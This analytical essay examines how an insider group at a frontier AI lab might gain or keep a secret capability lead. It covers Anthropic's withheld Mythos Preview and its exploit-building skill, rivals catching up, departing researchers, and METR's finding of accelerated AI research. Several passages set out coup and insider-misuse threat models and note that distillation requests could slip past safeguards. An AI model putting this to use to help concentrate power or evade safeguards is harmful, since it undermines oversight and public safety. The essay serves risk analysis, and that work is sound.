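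This estimate covers one skill, and GLM-5.3 may not match Mythos Preview in others. It also does not show how long the lead would have lasted if rivals had never been able to query a comparable Claude model. Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 on June 9, so Z.ai could have used that model's answers for about two months.

The lead over other American labs was much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and AISI counts both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Including the time Anthropic had its model privately before the announcement, its lead was 54 to 81 days, minus however long OpenAI had GPT-5.5 before releasing it. If OpenAI had it for two months, Anthropic's lead was three weeks at most.

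For an insider group, the lead over the nearest closed lab may matter more than the lead over open-weight models, because Davidson expects a second lab to provide much of the protection against a coup. The group would have trouble estimating its lead over closed labs because it could not see its rivals' private models.

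## Claude Mythos Preview, a model withheld from the public

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and build working attacks on them without human help. The company announced the model six weeks later but never sold it to the general public. For part of 2026, Anthropic therefore reserved a powerful capability for itself and for users it had chosen.

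### Who had the model, and who decided

Early results in training were strong enough to worry Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, its first such review. Staff then used the model heavily for coding and generating data, according to Anthropic's separate risk assessment.

The February date fits the forum comment about internal use. Counting from that date, the private period lasted 42 days, and Anthropic was 171 days ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. But staff first had an early version and got a stronger one later, so their lead with the stronger version was somewhat shorter.

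The model's existence became public before the six weeks were over. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes how human error and a badly configured website leaked a draft blog post warning about the model's hacking ability. Rivals therefore learned what was possible before Anthropic meant to tell them.

On April 7, Anthropic announced the model and a programme for using it defensively. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Partners could use it only for security work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. On June 2, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15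 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

Anthropic made these decisions itself, though it was talking to US officials about the model and let outside groups test it. Its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. It also chose the partners and set their security requirements. The company suggested that it might eventually be better for an independent body to run such work.

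The general launch came on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* presents two versions of one new model. Anyone could buy Fable 5, in which separate AI systems check requests and pass those about hacking, biology, chemistry or suspected distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, without the restrictions on hacking. (A US government order interrupted access to both later that month.)

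Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered the safeguards. The public therefore had a model of this class for most kinds of work 105 days after Anthropic's staff did, but access for hacking remained exclusive. Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks in Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts to get around the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same division in September, when Fable 5.1 went on general sale and Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

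Limited computing capacity also affected who could use the new model. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it once the company had enough capacity. An insider group would need only enough chips for its own use, so it could use a model long before its lab could sell it widely.

### How far ahead it was

An attacker has to find a software flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as two separate skills. For exploitation, it combines scores from about fifteen benchmarks into one index. The method places each test's difficulty and each model's ability on a single scale, so it can compare models that took different tests.

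Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025 and compared each new model with it:

months ahead = (model's score − score the trend predicts for that date) ÷ monthly rise in the trend

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models could be much smaller than the difference between the central estimates.

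Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend but less far ahead of its nearest rival, OpenAI, which was also ahead of the trend. If OpenAI had improved at the trend's pace after GPT-5.5, it would have reached Mythos Preview's level in August or early September, four to five months after Anthropic's announcement.

A later version of Claude Mythos Preview did much better than the early version that many people thought OpenAI had matched in April. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the early version completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 then did so in 2 of 10, which The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported as a match. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that Anthropic gave its partners the later version.

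| Simulated network | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, later version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company network, attempts completed | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Industrial network, attempts completed | 0 | 3 of 10 | 0 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, and neither network had anyone defending it. These results alone would not establish a large lead.

*How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May, pooled the public results then available and put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of the trend on hacking, with GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. Its best evidence was CyberGym, a benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. The analysis treats CyberGym as hard enough to separate strong models. Epoch AI thinks the best models have nearly reached the highest score they can fairly get, partly because some task descriptions are too vague.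 If so, a better model could not score much higher.

Newer and harder benchmarks support Epoch AI. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview got full control of the target program in 21 of 41 cases. Only one other model did so, in two cases and with the help of special software. Cheng and Lucas's team works at Anthropic, which ran the Claude trials itself, but the academics who designed the benchmark checked the transcripts.

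The sceptical analysis is stronger on price. GPT-5.5 cost a fifth to a quarter as much per token, so a user with a fixed budget could have bought many more attempts, which would help on tasks the model could sometimes do.

### Finding flaws

How much the model helps find flaws in practice is much less clear. Glasswing's partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months. Epoch AI found that in April, 21 large organisations published 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, and in May, 262% more. But those organisations had also begun to search much harder, with up to $100 million of free usage from Anthropic, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort.

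Some evidence suggests that other AI tools would have found the same flaws as Mythos Preview. The security company AISLE says that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already narrowed down where to look. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already run other AI tools on it before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms.

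Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered, which would save experts a lot of time. Outsiders could offset much of that advantage by running more searches with weaker models, so what an insider group would have had to itself was mostly the ability to exploit flaws.

### When rivals caught up

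OpenAI's GPT-5.6 surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, according to SC Media UK. It was released in the summer, roughly two months or more after the April announcement. This is only one benchmark, but Mythos Preview had been far ahead on it. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6's strongest security features to approved users, so a second lab had the capability but the public still did not.

The first comparable open-weight model came on August 14, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Anthropic had expected more time, predicting in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Two companies are fewer than the "many" it predicted, but after ten weeks one of them had a comparable model that it was willing to publish.

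*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that by late June, open-weight progress had already made it pointless to restrict such models. That was slightly early, because GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model at the time, was still well short of Mythos Preview. Seven weeks later, the claim in the title was fair for this one skill.

### What caused the jump

Outsiders can only guess how much compute Anthropic used to pretrain the model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, guessed about 10²⁷ operations in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), then lowered this to perhaps 5 × 10²⁶. The lower guess starts from Rainier, an Amazon data centre with about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which could in theory perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations a month. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic used a third of the chips for three months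 at 30% of their theoretical speed:

1.7 × 10²⁷ × 3 × ⅓ × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ operations

A commenter made different assumptions about the chips and got 1.3 × 10²⁷. The two guesses are fairly close, but they are about what Anthropic could have done with its chips and aren't evidence of what it did.

There is better evidence that the model was an unusually large advance for Anthropic. The company combined many internal and public benchmarks into an index of general ability, on which its best models had gained about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, was only about one point above the trend, within the margin of error. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* reported that Anthropic acknowledged at the time that Opus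 4.7 was the weaker model.

If Anthropic had found a method that improved all its models, or if its research as a whole had sped up, Opus 4.7 should probably have jumped too. A difference in size explains the pattern more simply. *Claude Mythos #3*, a commentary on the system card, likewise argues that a bigger model should be above the trend because it gains from its size as well as from the passage of time. Opus 4.7 does not rule out a better method, however. Anthropic may have settled Opus 4.7's design before the method was ready, or the method may work well only in very large models, as some published pretraining methods do.

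Part of the jump may also have been Anthropic catching up with other companies. *How good is Mythos?* estimated general ability on an index that covers every developer's models and found Mythos Preview only one to two months ahead of the trend.

Size is a less convincing explanation for the seven-month lead in exploitation. More pretraining usually improves many skills at once, so a much larger lead in one skill suggests that post-training contributed. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), which describes itself as highly speculative, suggests that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, which are easy to grade. But *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. Anthropic attributes the skill to the model's general ability in coding and reasoning, and training for long coding tasks could plausibly improve hacking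 without any effort aimed at hacking itself.

In its system card, Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to specific advances by human researchers, but withholds the details as "research-sensitive". Anthropic says it interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI models had not helped them significantly, and it showed outside reviewers more than it published. Without the withheld details, nobody else can tell how much of the jump these advances explain.

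The third explanation, that AI sped up the research behind the model, is the weakest of the three for this jump. Anthropic had only older, less capable Claude models while it was making the advances. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but that was after the company had built it. Anthropic calculated that the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the overall pace of progress, because research also depends on compute for experiments. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt doubts even the fourfold figure.

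A larger run combined with unpublished human research therefore seems the most likely explanation, with coding-focused post-training accounting for much of the extra gain in hacking. Each cause would give insiders a different kind of lead. On Greenblatt's lower guess, Anthropic used about 170,000 chips for three months. A rival that knew what to do but could spare only a tenth as many of the same chips would need 30 months for the same run. An advantage in post-training is much easier to copy. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* argues that compute does not really limit that kind of training, that other labs and open-source developers could recreate it within a year, and that the most dangerous information was that it worked, which anyone could infer from the announcement.

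GLM-5.3 is good evidence for the second view on hacking. Z.ai gained its model's hacking ability by scaling up post-training, so it did not need a new pretraining run on the scale of Anthropic's. It also had little chance to copy the skill directly. Z.ai was not among Anthropic's named partners for Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 was supposed to pass hacking requests and suspected distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. Some answers may have slipped past the safeguards, but the simplest reading is that a lab of Z.ai's size had enough compute to match the hacking lead. The lead in general ability may have depended more on pretraining and could have taken longer to match.

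### Glasswing and the danger of exclusive access

Glasswing can be read as an example of the problem Forethought describes. A private company found that it had a capability that would interest any state's security services, and its own staff decided who was important enough to protect. A hospital or foreign government outside the programme had to rely on weaker models until Anthropic let it in. No outside rules set the criteria, and the company could have chosen very differently without breaking its own safety policy. Anthropic may have acted responsibly throughout, but the next lab in that position, or the next chief executive, might act differently.

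Anthropic did roughly the opposite of what a group seeking power would do. Such a group would keep quiet about the flaws it had found, because a flaw is useful to an attacker only until someone fixes it. Anthropic reported flaws to the people who could fix them, paid for others to find more, and published a long account of what the model could do. By June, about 200 organisations were using the model to strengthen systems that attackers would want to break into. Even *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, which is suspicious of the publicity around the model, calls Glasswing the correct response because it used the short time before rivals caught up to protect important software.

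The reply is persuasive in this case. Glasswing reduced the value of Anthropic's exclusive access, at least for attacks on the partners' software, but more slowly than one would expect from the number of flaws discovered. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* found that faster discovery had not led to faster repairs, and Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need access to the best tools, about a thousand times as many as it had given access by then.

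Sharing the model with defenders also did not change the company's internal access. Partners could use the model to examine their own software, but they could not see what Anthropic's staff were doing with it. The system card mentions that during development the company also had a "helpful only" version, without any safeguards, which it used for some of its tests. A few senior people who misused such a version in March would have had weeks in which the public knew little or nothing about the model and the most important software was still unpatched. They would have needed permission to use it unobserved, but not any knowledge of how to build it that the rest of the company lacked.

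## What happened to researchers who left with know-how

Researchers who leave a lab take what they remember, but not its chips, trained models or data. Two companies led by former OpenAI executives, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, started with plenty of expertise and little compute. xAI and Meta could pay for enormous amounts of compute but had to recruit people who knew how to use it. Meta had a model near the frontier about ten months after it began rebuilding its team, and xAI needed about two years. By early December 2026, neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines Lab had publicly released a model near the frontier.

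### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024, six months after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, an OpenAI researcher. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese preview of SSI's first model, reports that SSI raised $2 billion in 2025 at a $32 billion valuation without any revenue, product or published research. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia, and had more than 50 employees, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

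SSI has not disclosed how much compute it has. Even if it spent all $7 billion on chips, that would cover less than five months of OpenAI's projected research and development compute for 2026.

In November 2025, Sutskever argued in an interview that AI was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. Eight months later, his company SSI announced that its research was now "worth scaling" and that Nvidia's money would let it "10x our compute in the next 12 months" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The two positions are compatible, since a lab can look for ideas in small experiments and then scale up the ones that work. But SSI evidently does not expect its ideas to be enough without the chips.

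One of SSI's investors said it would launch a model in August. The rumours concerned continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing after training as it reads new material. Globes suggested that this would make models more efficient and reduce the advantage of scale. If so, SSI would be the best candidate for a group that used a technique to beat richer rivals. But the evidence consists of investors' hints and social-media posts, and no release appears to have followed by early December. Nobody outside SSI can say how far it is from the frontier.

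### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Its co-founders included John Schulman, who had led development of the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. The lab raised $2 billion in its first funding round. In September 2026 it was in talks to raise at least $1 billion more at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion*. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) later put the raise at $5 billion to $6 billion.

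The lab released its first model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026, 17 months after its launch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate the pretraining compute. The model uses 41 billion parameters for each token and learned from 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video:

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about a forty-fifth of Greenblatt's lower guess for Claude Mythos Preview.

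Inkling was well behind the best closed models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that it scored 54.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, against 80.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 64.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab also found Inkling "materially below frontier capabilities" in tests related to loss of control, including sabotage and deception. Inkling trailed some open-weight models too, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 62.1% on SWE-bench Pro. Raschka points out, however, that Inkling did better at following instructions and recalling facts, and that small differences mean little because the scores come from different test setups.

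The former OpenAI leaders behind Inkling drew on DeepSeek-V3 for its architecture, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited by 箫雨 (2026) in *OpenAI前女CTO创业发布首款AI模型*. Raschka adds that post-training began with examples generated by open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Most of the post-training compute then went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks, nearly six times as many as R1-Zero made. The team may have thought published Chinese methods were as good as anything it had learned at OpenAI, or it may have wanted to avoid anything OpenAI could call a secret.

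The lab's expertise is easier to see in its efficiency. Two weeks after Inkling, it released a model that performed about as well with only 12 billion active parameters, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). In November it released Inkling 2 Small, with 17 billion. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model solved an average of 54 of 69 tasks in a test of writing fast GPU code, against 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That result is respectable for a model of its size but below the frontier.

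Thinking Machines may soon have much more compute. In March, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a deal for at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, with deployment planned for early 2027. The models it has released so far therefore show what its researchers could do without those chips.

### xAI and Meta

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. The company had no training system, dataset or working organisation, but it had some expertise, because Musk's eleven co-founders included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Between May 2024 and July 2025 it raised about $22 billion in equity and debt. In 2024 it built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in about four months, and then doubled it.

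xAI came close to the frontier with Grok 3 in February 2025, 23 months after the company was founded. Grok 4, trained with far more reinforcement learning, led several benchmarks when it came out that July, 28 months after the founding. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

xAI found it harder to stay in front. It has since merged with SpaceX, and Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, list its Grok 4.5 among the major releases of July 2026. On a leaderboard in the Thinking Machines Lab announcement, where people compare AI-built web apps without knowing which model made them, Grok 4.5 scored 1271, Inkling 1257 and Claude Fable 5 1329. Web design is a narrow test, but a company with one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips was only slightly ahead of a start-up's first model. Since SpaceX has capacity to rent to its rivals, a shortage of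 chips is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Meta already had chips and experienced researchers, yet its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025. That June, it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI division. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some more than $100 million. SSI reportedly turned down an offer from Meta to buy it, but Gross left to join Meta.

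The new division released Muse Spark in April 2026, about ten months after the hiring campaign began. It was competitive with the leading models on many tests, though not the best overall. Version 1.1 followed in July, and an open version, Muse Spark Open, was available by November. Thinking Machines Lab gives scores for both Muse Spark Open and Inkling 2 Small on five coding and research tests, and Inkling 2 Small did better on all five. Companies do not always publish the weights of their strongest models, so these scores are weak evidence about Meta's best work.

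Meta has not disclosed Muse Spark's training compute, and its capital spending of about $72 billion in 2025 also paid for the data centres behind its social networks and advertising. Meta said its new pretraining recipe needed less than a tenth as much compute to match the performance of Llama 4 Maverick, its model from a year earlier. If methods across the industry improved threefold over that year, the remaining factor of three or more could come from what Meta's new staff knew. This is a rough calculation based on a company's account of its own work, but it is the nearest thing here to a measure of know-how in units of compute.

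| Company | Start | Money | Compute | Time to a near-frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Founded June 2024 | $7 billion raised | Undisclosed; tenfold increase planned by July 2027 | No public model after 30 months |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Launched February 2025 | $2 billion first round; later talks on $5–6 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain Inkling | Not reached; first model after 17 months |
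| xAI | Founded March 2023 | About $22 billion from May 2024 to July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 | 23 months to Grok 3, 28 to Grok 4 |
| Meta | Rebuilt from June 2025 | About $72 billion of capital spending in 2025 | Undisclosed for Muse Spark | 10 months |

### Can the comparison separate skill from chips?

Of the four companies, only the two with the most compute reached the frontier. But they are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to show that compute matters more than expertise.

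Expertise also attracts money to buy chips. Investors valued SSI at $32 billion based on its founders' reputations, and Globes expects much of Nvidia's investment to return to Nvidia as orders for processors. A group of well-known researchers therefore doesn't stay short of compute for long, and if SSI releases a leading model in 2027, it will have had both expertise and compute. Researchers also leave these startups for larger companies. Besides Gross, Meta hired Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, and two more of that lab's co-founders went back to OpenAI in January 2026.

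The companies had different goals. SSI planned from the start to avoid frequent releases, so its lack of releases is weak evidence of failure. Thinking Machines designed Inkling as an affordable model for customers to adapt, though it could have afforded to train a larger one. At DeepSeek's cost per operation for V3, Inkling's pretraining would have cost roughly $20 million, about 1% of the lab's first funding round. A run the size of Grok 4's would have cost around $850 million at the same rate, which a lab with $2 billion could hardly risk on one attempt.

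Departing staff also take only part of their old lab's know-how with them. Frontier labs divide the work among hundreds of people, and someone who designed the reinforcement learning may know little about how colleagues filtered the pretraining data. Thinking Machines Lab had to assemble its own data and began doing so in 2025, according to its *Training Data Documentation*.

The methods researchers take with them go out of date. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, a recipe from May 2024, when Sutskever left OpenAI, would need about 16 times as much compute as a December 2026 recipe to get the same result. That is an upper limit on the loss, because researchers keep reading and inventing after they leave. Because recipes go out of date, a departing researcher's judgement about what to try next is probably worth more than any particular recipe.

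Meta's history is more informative than the comparison between companies. Meta had abundant compute before and after June 2025, but it got close to the frontier only after it changed its staff and methods. Its spending also rose, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the new staff. Still, Llama 4 is good evidence that compute is not enough without the right know-how, and Meta's quick recovery suggests that within a year, a rich company can hire much of the know-how it lacks.

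No group is publicly known to have reached the frontier by technique alone. DeepSeek came closest with R1, but only after spending heavily on hardware. The most successful breakaway is Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Its Claude 3 models caught up with GPT-4 about three years later, in March 2024, after Amazon and Google had committed some $6 billion to Anthropic.

### What trade-secret law can stop

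American law lets a company sue anyone who takes, reveals or uses its trade secrets improperly, if it made reasonable efforts to keep them secret. Courts can order a former employee to return files or stop using a particular method. However, under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court cannot block someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows. California, where most leading American labs are based, also does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Rivals are free to discover the same method independently or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully.

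The law is strongest when someone copies files, as Linwei Ding did. Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, while setting up an AI company in China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors had a record of the copying to show the jury. An engineer who tells a new employer in conversation that a certain kind of training works, or that another is a waste of time, leaves no such record, even if the information is legally a secret.

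The verdict also came almost three years after Ding made his last copies. A civil court can issue a temporary order much faster, but only once the company has noticed the theft and can describe what it lost. When competitors catch up within months, a conviction years later may punish the thief without preserving the company's lead.

### If the group breaks away

A small group that left its lab with a secret technique would give up most of what made the technique useful. Suppose its first model took as little compute to train as Inkling, while a rival's took as much as Grok 4. The group would need a compute-equivalent gain of about 45-fold from the technique to match the rival, and a threefold gain would leave it far behind. The group would also lose access to its old lab's unreleased models, environments and data, while any colleagues who knew the technique could keep using it with the lab's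 chips.

Raising money would solve some of this, but past cases suggest it would take years, and the group would have to persuade investors and a chip supplier that it had something valuable. Joining a rich company that had fallen behind would be quicker. Meta needed only ten months, but its new recruits had to share what they knew with their colleagues, and Meta's executives kept control of the chips. A group that joined on those terms would lose the exclusive access it wanted.

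A group seeking power therefore has good reason to stay inside its lab, where it can use the secret and the chips together. The people most likely to leave may be those who object to what the group is doing. Even without taking any files, they could shorten the group's lead considerably by joining a competitor that already has enough compute.

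## Anthropic's faster research in 2026 and whether a secret lead can renew itself

A researcher who leaves a lab knows only what it had discovered by then, while the colleagues who stay keep discovering things. This is the strongest argument that secret techniques could sustain a lead. Any one technique may stay secret for only months, as OpenAI's reasoning method did. But if a group's AI systems keep finding new techniques, the group will have another secret each time it loses one, and each improvement in its AI could speed up the search for the next.

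Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected labs to find algorithmic secrets worth ten to a hundred times as much compute, and thought automated researchers might later fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. He also warned that American labs guarded these secrets so badly that China would be able to take them. Better security can prevent theft, but a rival may still find the same method on its own. DeepSeek did much of the research for R1 itself before releasing the model in January 2025.

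The idea that AI would speed up AI research was mostly a forecast in 2024, but by late 2026 a frontier lab had measured the effect internally.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

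The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models and the date each became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try those models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they had in the earlier period.

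| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The result of 1.4 could mean that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. It could also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

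The unreleased models make it more likely that the change is lasting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and ordinary progress otherwise. The later internal models do not fit that pattern, and including them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

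### Why Anthropic sped up

Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but METR was confident that the growth had not sped up enough to explain the faster progress. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The 80% is a judgement with little public support. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

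In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist instead attributes Anthropic's acceleration to large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which produced gains later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score on Epoch's public index began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models produced that change, and Anthropic's showed no such acceleration until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same amount.

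The comment plausibly explains how the acceleration began, and METR also thought non-AI factors mattered at that stage. It is less convincing about October 2026, because METR saw evidence about the causes that nostalgebraist could not see. Anthropic had also sold a reasoning model since February 2025, so the explanation works only if the company scaled up the training behind such models much later.

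If AI caused the acceleration, an insider group at Anthropic could use that AI to keep producing new secrets. If reinforcement learning caused it, Anthropic was catching up on a method whose basic recipe DeepSeek had published in January 2025. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic removed METR's main reasons for its view from the public report.

### What the redactions reveal

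Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the redactions removed most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reports that they covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that other labs could learn from the details how to go faster.

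The redactions are good evidence that Anthropic thinks a written description of its research would help competitors. Even a forecast could be useful, because a rival could learn from it which kinds of research Anthropic expected to succeed.

The redactions are much weaker evidence of how valuable the secrets are. Redacting a paragraph takes almost no effort, so Anthropic would do it even if the paragraph would save a rival only a few weeks. Anthropic also had ordinary commercial reasons for discretion. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The redactions also don't show how much compute a rival would need to use the hidden information.

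*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Anthropic had also withheld details of the research behind Mythos Preview. Z.ai still matched that model's hacking ability about four months after the announcement, so a company's refusal to publish is a poor guide to how long its advantage will last.

### When outsiders learned of the acceleration

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating that research.

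In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, the company was less definite. It put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Brinsa notes that it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

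On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on expected models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment saying that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably had not met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the filing concerned where the research is going.

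People inside Anthropic therefore knew for months that the pace might have doubled, while the public had only the more reassuring version. An insider group would benefit from such a delay even without a secret technique, because rivals and governments would plan around the old pace and think they had more time than they did.

### Can research speed up without more chips?

AI agents can write code and suggest experiments very quickly, but a lab must still run the experiments on chips. Researchers disagree about whether this limits how much research can speed up. An insider group with a fixed share of its lab's chips could renew its lead indefinitely only if the limit were weak.

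Cotra estimates how much extra labour would be needed to double the overall pace. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to make up the whole difference. Suppose methods used to supply half of all progress:

2 = 0.5 + 0.5 × speed-up in methods

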